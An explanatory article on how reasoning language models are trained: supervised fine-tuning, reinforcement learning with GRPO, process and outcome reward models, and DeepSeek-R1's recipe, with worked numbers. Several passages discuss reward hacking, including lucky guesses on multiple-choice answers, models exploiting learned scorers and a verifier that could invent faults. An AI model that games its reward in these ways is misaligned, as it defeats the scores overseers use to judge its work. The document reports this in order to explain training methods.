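# Reinforcement fine-tuning and cold-start reasoning data in the training of reasoning models

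## What a reasoning model is and the two ways to train one

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Developers train such models in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Most published recipes combine the two, and much research concerns their order and proportions. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, uses "reasoning" only to mean that a model writes intermediate text that works through a task step by step, and warns against equating this with human reasoning.

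### From predicting text to writing out steps

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A base model has learned only to predict the next token, from a very large body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a base model called DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens.

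A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Developers usually fix this with SFT on pairs of instructions and responses.

A chain of thought is the working a model writes before its answer, and a single piece of such working is called a reasoning trace. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) obtained chains of thought without training, by placing a few worked examples (eight, in most of its arithmetic tests) before the question. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after an example that gave only the answer, but when the example included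 the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

Two control experiments tested why this helps. In one, the model printed a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no written reasoning. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as ordinary prompting, so the benefit seems to come from writing the steps in words before the answer. The method helped only very large models, of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Wei and colleagues also suggested that the chain of thought could show how the model might have reached its answer, though they left open how fully it accounts for the underlying computation. Monitorability is how well an overseer can learn from such text what a model is doing.

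A reasoning model learns through training to write out its reasoning, and its traces are much longer, often thousands of tokens, and tend to include checking and backtracking. Guo and colleagues print a trace from an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling of DeepSeek-R1 that they trained with RL directly from the base model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides twice, gets an unwieldy fourth-degree equation, and then breaks off to write, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and works through it again.

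### The two objectives

SFT starts from a question x and a written trace y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the model π so as to reduce this loss:

loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

π(yₜ | …) is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the example, given the question and the example's preceding tokens. Suppose the question is "What is 3 + 6?" and the example is "It is 9", treated as three tokens. The model gives "It" a probability of 0.5, "is" 0.8 and "9" 0.25. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 2.30, and more than half of it comes from "9", the least likely token. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.51 + 0.11 + 0.69 = 1.31. The probability of the whole example, the product of the three, rises from 0.10 to 0.27.

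*ReFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes the loss as this sum, while *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) divides it by the length of the example. Either way, it is the same loss used to train the base model, applied to different text. Lambert notes one practical change, skipping the question's tokens during training so that the model learns to write responses rather than users' questions.

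The formula does not depend on whether the example is right. If the example had read "It is 8", the same procedure would have made 8 more likely. The formula also gives no credit for "3 + 6 = 9", an equally good answer in other words.

RL replaces the written example with a score r(x, y) for whatever the model itself writes. Training seeks to increase the expected score:

J = E[ r(x, y) ], with y sampled from π(· | x)

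A verifier, a program that checks correctness, returns 1 if the final number is 9 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the untrained model writes "It is 9" with probability 0.10, "3 + 6 = 9" with probability 0.20, and something wrong the rest of the time. The expected reward is then 0.30, and training can raise it by making either correct response more common. The verifier's score is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. A process reward scores each step of the working.

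A model can write too many possible texts to list, so in practice training estimates the expectation from a sample of answers. Wang and colleagues show that SFT and RL then work similarly, since each update in both methods changes the log-probability of a text by an amount that depends on a coefficient. SFT takes the text from a fixed collection and always uses a coefficient of 1, while RL takes the text from the model and uses a coefficient that depends on the reward. Many RL algorithms first subtract a baseline from the reward, so that answers scoring below the baseline get a negative coefficient and become less likely. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, calculates its baseline from the other answers to the same question.

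The general objective often carries a penalty as well:

J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is a reference model, usually the model before RL. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have dropped this term, because training runs have grown longer and rewards from verifiers are less prone to over-optimisation than those from learned models of human preference.

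### What each method needs, and where it falls short

SFT needs written traces, and good ones are expensive. People can write them, or another model can, in which case the training is called distillation. A developer can also use rejection sampling, which means generating many answers and keeping the correct ones as training examples. RL doesn't need traces, only questions and a way to check the answers, such as a stored number for a mathematics problem or tests for a program.

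Luong and colleagues compared SFT alone with a short round of SFT followed by RL, using the same training questions and two models of about 7 billion parameters. The RL reward was based on the final answer. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, accuracy with reasoning in ordinary language rose from 43.6 per cent with SFT alone to 53.3 per cent with SFT and RL for CodeLLAMA, and from 42.7 to 48.1 per cent for Galactica. The SFT traces came from GPT-3.5-turbo, generally one for each question, so the comparison does not show how SFT would have performed with better or more varied examples.

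On MathQA, where the answers are multiple-choice letters, Galactica gained almost nothing (58.07 against 58.13 per cent). Luong and colleagues suspected reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A model can pick the right letter by luck after faulty working, and an outcome reward then reinforces that working. How often this happens depends on the task. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which a prompted model reached correct GSM8K answers, and found only two that did so by coincidence. However, that model had not been trained against a score, and GSM8K answers are numbers, which are harder to guess than letters.

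A model that only imitates is limited by its examples. Guo and colleagues argue that human-written responses often leave out the reflection and checking that a model would benefit from learning, and that SFT on these responses may hinder the model's exploration of better strategies.

RL has a different weakness, which is that it can only strengthen what the model already produces occasionally. If all attempts at a question fail, or all succeed, they score the same and the update has no better attempts to reinforce. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has about a 1.6 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so it learns nothing from most of the computation spent on that problem.

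RL also does not train for qualities the score leaves out. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose rewards covered correctness and basic formatting, became good at mathematics, but its reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed languages. Tasks such as creative writing have no dependable verifier. A learned model can supply the score, but the longer training runs, the more likely the model being trained is to learn to exploit the scorer. For such tasks, Guo and colleagues used human-annotated examples and limited RL to a few hundred steps.

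### "Reinforcement fine-tuning" and "cold start"

"Reinforcement fine-tuning" (RFT) and "cold-start data" both have more than one meaning. Broadly, RFT is any reinforcement learning (RL) applied to an already trained language model. Luong and colleagues used "reinforced fine-tuning" for their own procedure, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by RL, and *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the same sequence "reinforcement fine-tuning".

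OpenAI uses the name "reinforcement fine-tuning" for a product. According to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, a customer supplies prompts and a grader, OpenAI's term for whatever scores the answers. The platform samples several answers to each prompt, grades them and updates the model towards the higher grades. The service opened to verified organisations in 2025 for one reasoning model, o4-mini, and OpenAI has since announced that it is deprecating the graders. Wang and colleagues use the abbreviation RFT differently, to mean SFT on the correct answers left after rejection sampling.

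When RL begins from a base model, few of the early attempts are any good and training can be unstable. This problem is called a "cold start", and the phrase has also come to describe the remedy. Cold-start data are long reasoning traces on which developers fine-tune the model before RL begins, so that it already writes in a usable format and succeeds some of the time. Guo and colleagues collected thousands of these traces for DeepSeek-R1 and used none for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The "warm-up" in Luong and colleagues' procedure serves much the same purpose.

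### How researchers measure the results

Because a model samples its answers, it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The usual measure, pass@1, is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, pass@1 equals the expected reward. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated pass@k by drawing n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that were correct:

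pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all problems

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no correct answer. With 10 answers of which 2 are correct, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

The gap between the two measures can be wide. Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8 per cent of 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2 per cent with 100. But pass@k counts a problem as solved even if no one can pick out the correct answer. An improved version of Codex produced at least one working program in 100 samples for 77.5 per cent of problems. When Chen and colleagues chose the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average log-probability per token, that sample worked for 44.5 per cent of problems.

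A common test for mathematics is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), taken by students who have done well in earlier rounds of the American competitions. According to the Mathematical Association of America, it has 15 questions to be answered in three hours, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program can therefore check the answers easily, and a blind guess is almost never right. With so few questions, each one is worth nearly 7 percentage points, so Guo and colleagues averaged over 16 answers to each question when they tracked DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during RL.

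Scores also depend on the number of samples. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1, the company's first reasoning model, averaged 74 per cent on the same exams with one sample per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 samples gave 83 per cent, and using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 samples gave 93 per cent. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, averaged 12 per cent.

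### A short chronology

- January 2022: Wei and colleagues publish chain-of-thought prompting.
- January 2024: Luong and colleagues publish their combination of SFT and RL for mathematics problems.
- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview, an early version of o1, and attributes its reasoning to large-scale RL. OpenAI has since withdrawn o1-preview from its programming interface.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1, with its weights and an account of its training. More than twenty other notable technical reports on reasoning models follow within the year, by Lambert's list.
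- September 2025: the journal *Nature* publishes the DeepSeek-R1 paper.
- July 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in three sizes, each with roughly five or six settings for how much reasoning to do. Raschka describes reasoning models as by now a standard part of model releases.

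## Step-by-step annotation by people and rewards for each step

People can supervise a model's reasoning directly by writing worked solutions for it to imitate, or by marking each step of the model's own solutions right or wrong. In the early 2020s researchers tried both, mostly on mathematics. By late 2025 RL that rewards correct final answers had become the conventional approach, according to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Scoring the reasoning steps still has some uses, and DeepSeek has returned to it for mathematical proofs.

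### From human solutions to the model's own

GSM8K comes with a written solution to each of its 7,473 training problems, and SFT on those solutions is the simplest form of human supervision. But people have to write new solutions for every new subject. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reduced the human writing to about ten examples.

Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, is a loop. They put the examples in the prompt and have the model write its reasoning and an answer for every training question. They fine-tune only on the attempts with correct answers, then use the new model to produce the next batch. Each round of fine-tuning starts again from the original model to limit overfitting.

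The loop stalls on its own because the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong. For these questions, STaR adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, has the model write reasoning that leads to it, and removes the hint before training. In a test on two-digit addition, one round with hints raised accuracy from under 1 per cent to 32 per cent.

Without the hints, STaR is repeated rejection sampling. Zelikman and colleagues also showed that it approximates RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The direction in which RL moves the model's parameters is then

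∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y sampled from π(· | x)

A wrong attempt has r = 0, so it drops out of the sum as if it had been discarded. GRPO also uses wrong attempts, by giving them negative coefficients.

The base model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, STaR reached 72.5 per cent. GPT-J scored 60.0 per cent when fine-tuned on answers without working, and GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0 per cent when fine-tuned the same way. School mathematics was still hard for a model this small, which scored 10.7 per cent on GSM8K with STaR and 5.8 per cent when fine-tuned on answers alone.

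STaR's filter lets lucky guesses through, and a random guess on CommonsenseQA is right one time in five. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to collect more correct answers, the resulting models got worse because more of the correct answers came with faulty reasoning.

### How each kind of reward scores a lucky answer

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example from a model they trained in much the same way as STaR. The model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and gave the correct answer, 12.

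A check on the final answer gives this solution full marks. A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained on marked steps to estimate the probability that each step is correct. Comparing whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) multiplied them to estimate the probability that every step is correct. The table applies this rule to three answers to the face-mask problem, using step scores invented for illustration.

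| Solution | Outcome reward | Step scores | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 masks a day; two days, so 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 6 masks a day; "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | 0.95, 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 masks a day; two days, so 6 × 2 = 14 | 0 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05 |

The outcome reward does not distinguish the sound solution from the lucky one. It also gives no credit for the correct first step of the solution that ends in 14.

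The product has its own drawback because it falls as solutions get longer. Forty steps scored at 0.95 each give a product of 0.13, hardly more than the lucky two-step solution. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, and Lightman and colleagues found that it worked about as well on their data.

### School mathematics: similar answers, sounder working

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task, using GSM8K and a model with 70 billion parameters. Annotators read the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, defined as a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. The researchers dropped about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed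 too often or flagged a problem as ambiguous. That left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with a correct answer, how often the reasoning contained a mistake. Each system generated 96 solutions to a problem, and they chose one by majority vote over the answers or with the help of a reward model. Some of the reward models were outcome reward models (ORMs), which learn only from whether a solution's final answer was correct.

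| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answer (%) | Faulty working behind a right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| RL on final answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| SFT on human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| SFT on human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| SFT, then RL against an ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
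| SFT, then RL against a PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

RL on final answers produced nearly as many correct answers as imitation of human solutions, using a few tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds. Its reasoning steps were worse, although the measurements of them are noisy. For example, the 19.8 per cent figure is an average across raters, and would be 7.9 per cent if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, or 31.7 per cent if it counted when either rater saw it.

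Surprisingly, the ORM's predictions at each step agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a model learns to recognise a correct step more easily than to calculate the answer. They warned that this result may be specific to mathematics, where faulty working seldom leads to the right answer.

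The last two rows are the most relevant to how later models were trained. With RL on top of SFT, step labels had no visible advantage over outcome labels. The researchers used a simple kind of RL, picking the highest-scoring samples and fine-tuning on them. For the PRM, they made the selection one step at a time, generating 96 candidates for the next step, keeping the best and continuing from there.

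### PRM800K and choosing the best of many solutions

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They took the problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The model wrote its solutions one step per line, and labellers who had passed a screening marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. OpenAI publicly released the resulting dataset, PRM800K, which holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

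The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since each of these must contain a mistake the PRM had missed. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that randomly chosen solutions would take about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same result. They trained the PRM using only the labels up to the first wrong step in each solution.

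In a best-of-N test, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each problem and counted it as solved if the solution the PRM scored highest had the right answer. Choosing by PRM score solved 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for an ORM and 69.6 per cent for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions per problem. It also held on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams that the model could not have seen in training. With 100 solutions per question, the PRM reached 72.9 per cent, the ORM 63.8 per cent and majority voting 61.3 per cent.

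The main comparison was uneven because the ORM had been trained on a different set of solutions, about ten times as large. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels, which came from the large PRM instead of human labellers. The models trained on step labels still did better at every dataset size. The results also suggest that a small amount of step labelling does about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling, and that the advantage of step labels appears when both are plentiful. This may explain why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference in final answers.

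Their explanation is that a mark on a step shows where the mistake is. Most attempts at a hard problem go wrong somewhere, so knowing only that an attempt failed provides little information. They also expected a safety benefit, since step rewards favour reasoning that people have endorsed. However, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which announced the work, cautioned that no one knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics. The experiments also tested the PRM only as a way to choose among finished solutions, not as a reward for training the model that writes them.

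### Why DeepSeek gave up step rewards and tree search

DeepSeek tried PRMs as training rewards while developing DeepSeek-R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping them.

The first is that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. A GSM8K solution usually has one calculation per line, but a long reasoning trace may begin one approach, identify an error and backtrack. It is unclear whether an error that is later corrected should count against the trace. Even in mathematics, earlier work had never formally defined a correct step, according to *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which proposes that any solution containing an incorrect step must end in a wrong answer. By that definition, the face-mask solution has no incorrect step, because it ends in the correct answer, 12.

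DeepSeek's second reason is that steps are hard to judge. Human marking does not scale, and automatic marking may not be good enough. The usual automatic method, which *MM-PRM* (2025) describes, has a model continue the solution many times from a given step and scores the step by the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 do, the step scores 0.75. This measures whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is true, so the "2 days in a day" step would probably score well. *P2S* (2026) also points out that the computation required becomes prohibitive as the reasoning gets longer. Generating 16 continuations from each step of a 200-step trace would mean 3,200 continuations.

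The third reason is that a PRM, like any other learned scorer, is open to reward hacking. Retraining the PRM to counter this takes more computation and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek therefore used only rule-based checks for its reasoning tasks.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. The search treats a solution as a path through a tree, explores many branches and spends more effort on the promising ones. DeepSeek prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags and used a value model, which estimates how likely a partial answer is to succeed, to guide the search. It then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the cycle.

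The cycle did not keep improving the model. Text has exponentially more possible continuations than chess. DeepSeek capped the number of branches from each point, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model guided every step of the search, and good step-by-step estimates are hard to learn. AlphaGo had relied on a value model that improved steadily through training, which DeepSeek could not reproduce with text.

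*DeepSeek-R1* reports no measurements for either attempt, and it states that the failures do not show that the methods are incapable of producing good reasoning models. It also says that a PRM is good at reranking a model's answers and can help guide a search, and that tree search can improve answers when paired with a value model trained beforehand. Its objection to PRMs is that their benefit in large-scale RL did not justify the extra computation. This is compatible with Lightman and colleagues' results, which came from reranking, and with the small difference that Uesato and colleagues found under RL.

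### Process rewards in 2025 and 2026

Research on PRMs continued after DeepSeek-R1, and much of it is aimed at removing the human labeller. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2025) lists PRMs for mathematics, computer code, web navigation, robotics and medical reasoning. Many get their labels from sampled continuations, running code or formal proof tools. Others still use people for some of the labelling. ActPRM, for example, uses a human annotator only when the automatic signals are uncertain.

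Several RL methods give priority to the final-answer check and use step scores for finer distinctions. *VeriGate* (2026) adds step rewards to GRPO under the control of an answer verifier, on the grounds that a PRM can be biased and open to hacking. Posterior GRPO, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it, rewards the quality of the reasoning behind a program only if the program is correct. On the face-mask problem, a rule of this kind would give nothing to the solution that ends in 14 and would rank the sound solution above the lucky one. To reduce the work of retraining, PRIME, which the same survey covers, derives step rewards from outcome labels and updates the reward model on the attempts that RL already produces.

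The gains still seem larger for search than for training. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained a PRM on limited step labels and plentiful outcome labels. Compared with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an established PRM, it improved results by an average of 2.1 per cent in RL and 5.6 per cent in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the best.

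Evidence from outside mathematics is less favourable to process reward models (PRMs). *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared them with outcome reward models across 14 domains and contradicted the common assumption that PRMs are better, which rested mainly on mathematics and neighbouring subjects. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that even within mathematics, PRMs often fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Tree search has also returned to training with *DeepSearch* (2025), which builds it into RL with checkable answers. It chooses the next partial solution to extend from across the whole tree, whereas the standard method works down from the question each time.

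DeepSeek returned to rewarding the reasoning itself in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs. A proof often has no final number to check, so the reward has to depend on the argument. Shao and colleagues avoided having to define steps by scoring whole proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the team used RL to train a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If the verifier's output had the right format, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's.

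A verifier could earn this reward in full by correctly predicting a score of 0.5, even if the faults it listed did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to assess whether the listed faults were real and justified the predicted score, and multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's own score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. However, both figures came from the meta-verifier, whose scores were also part of the reward, so they may overstate the improvement.

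The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward, again provided the format is right, is

R = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-assessment)

A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model correctly explains in its self-assessment why the proof fails, but nothing if the model claims the proof is perfect, since the claimed score is then as far as possible from the true one. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, which the system had chosen after generating and checking many candidates for each problem.

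Human scoring became a bottleneck as the proofs improved and their errors grew subtler. Shao and colleagues replaced it with repeated checks, in which the verifier analyses each proof many times and the meta-verifier reviews every reported fault. A proof gets the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses support, or a 1 if the reviews confirm no faults. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure produced all the labels, a job mathematicians had done at the start.

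## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL alone, on questions whose answers a program can check. It used GRPO, an algorithm its researchers had introduced in 2024 as an alternative to the standard method that uses fewer computing resources. Other groups have since found biases in GRPO, and DeepSeek itself has dropped part of the original formula.

### One training step

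Take a single question x. The model writes G separate answers to it, y₁ to y_G, and a verifier gives each one a reward r. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, G was 16. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages for other groups are as follows.

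| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

Rare successes and rare failures both count heavily. (In the top and bottom rows, the formula divides zero by zero, which software usually avoids by adding a tiny constant to the denominator.) All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so on the face-mask problem, training would reinforce the false step "2 days in a day" along with the rest of the solution.

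The update changes the model so as to increase this objective, which *DeepSeek-R1* gives in slightly different notation:

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·Kᵢ ) ]

ρᵢ = π(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x)

Kᵢ = π₀(yᵢ | x) / π(yᵢ | x) − log( π₀(yᵢ | x) / π(yᵢ | x) ) − 1

- E[…] is the average over questions from the training set and the answers sampled for them, and (1/G) Σᵢ is the average over one group.
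- π is the model as it stands now, and π_old is the version that wrote the answers.
- ρᵢ is the ratio of the answer's probability now to its probability when the model wrote it.
- clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) equals ρᵢ inside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and the nearer limit outside it. The setting ε fixes the width of the range.
- min takes the smaller of the two products.
- π₀ is the reference model, Kᵢ estimates the KL divergence from it, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

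The ratio matters because DeepSeek used each round of sampling for several updates. The model generated 8,192 answers at a time, which DeepSeek split at random into 16 batches of 512, with one update per batch. Every ratio is 1 for the first batch, but by the last batch the model has gone through 15 updates since it generated the answers.

Clipping limits how far these updates can push any one answer. If ε is 0.2, a correct answer stops contributing once its probability exceeds 1.2 times the original, because further increases no longer raise the minimum. A wrong answer stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.8 times the original. If a wrong answer has become more likely, the minimum keeps the unclipped value, so training can still correct it. DeepSeek reports using a much looser limit, ε = 10, for the first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1. It found that a low ε excluded many tokens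 from the update and hurt performance, while a high one risked instability.

The KL penalty was small compared with the advantages, which were around 1. If an answer has become twice as likely as it was under the reference model, the KL estimate K is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. DeepSeek multiplied K by a coefficient β of 0.001, which makes the penalty about 0.0002. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the model close to its starting point.

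### Questions that are too hard or too easy

When all 16 answers are wrong, or all correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If the model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group contains at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

The chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct is 56 per cent at a success rate of 5 per cent, but only 1.6 per cent at a success rate of 0.1 per cent. Each DeepSeek-R1-Zero update used 32 questions. If they all had a 5 per cent success rate, about 18 would produce a correct answer to reinforce. At 0.1 per cent, there would be about one such question in every two updates on average. Easy questions also waste computation, because at a success rate of 95 per cent, all 16 answers are correct 44 per cent of the time.

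The task's difficulty therefore needs to suit the model. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to get out of a room. Every attempt would have succeeded with the 20 moves that the original games allowed, so the experimenters cut the limit to between 4 and 7.

When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, the advantages are zero if the reward measures only correctness. *EFRame* (2025) points out that any secondary reward will then determine the advantages. Suppose all 16 answers are wrong but 15 of them earn a point for correct formatting. Those 15 each get an advantage of +0.26, and the badly formatted one gets −3.87. Reducing the formatting reward to 0.01 would not help, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion and the advantages stay the same.

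DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for formatting, so such groups could teach it formatting even when they taught it no mathematics. That is fairly harmless, but a reward for brevity could reinforce wrong answers for being short. A simple remedy, described in *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a small science and mathematics model, is to multiply the accuracy and formatting rewards instead of adding them, so that a wrong answer scores zero however well it is formatted.

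### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was the sum of two equally weighted rule-based scores, one for accuracy and one for formatting. To score accuracy, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer, or compiled the model's code and ran it against test cases. The model had to put mathematical answers in a set form, such as inside a box, so that the program could check them reliably. For the formatting score, the model had to enclose its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag.

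DeepSeek placed each question in a short template describing a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant first reasons through it and then answers, with the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. It left out any instructions on how to reason, such as checking the work or trying other approaches, because it wanted to observe what the model would develop through RL.

DeepSeek reported using 26,000 reasoning questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, and it excluded mathematical proofs. The science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options. A model that guesses on a four-option question gets 4 of 16 answers right on average. With that result, each correct guess gets the same +1.73 as a correct answer in the worked example.

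| Setting | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|
| Training steps (updates) | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 32, with 16 answers each |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 |
| KL weight β | 0.001 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 (the model's own probabilities, unaltered) |
| Maximum answer length | 32,768 tokens, rising to 65,536 at step 8,200 |
| Hardware | 512 Nvidia H800 processors for about 198 hours |

At an assumed rental price of 2 dollars per processor-hour, the run cost about 202,000 dollars.

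The published figures for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training are inconsistent. At 32 questions a step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions, counting repeats. The four categories contain 80,000 questions in total, so the model would have gone through them about 4.2 times, but DeepSeek states that training lasted 1.6 epochs, or passes through the data, which would require 208,000 questions. The description of the programming data also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems, which may be additional, but including them only lowers the number of passes to 3.8. Also adding the 66,000 general questions that DeepSeek lists for DeepSeek-R1 would lower it to 2.2. Either DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on more questions than the paper lists, or one of the figures is wrong, so it is unclear how many times each question was used.

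### What the training achieved

Over these steps, pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised the final score to 86.7 per cent. On MATH, whose problems are graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there. The largest improvement was on level 5, from about 55 to 90 per cent.

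The answers also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although length was not part of the reward. Accuracy and length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit, which suggests the old limit had been cutting off useful reasoning.

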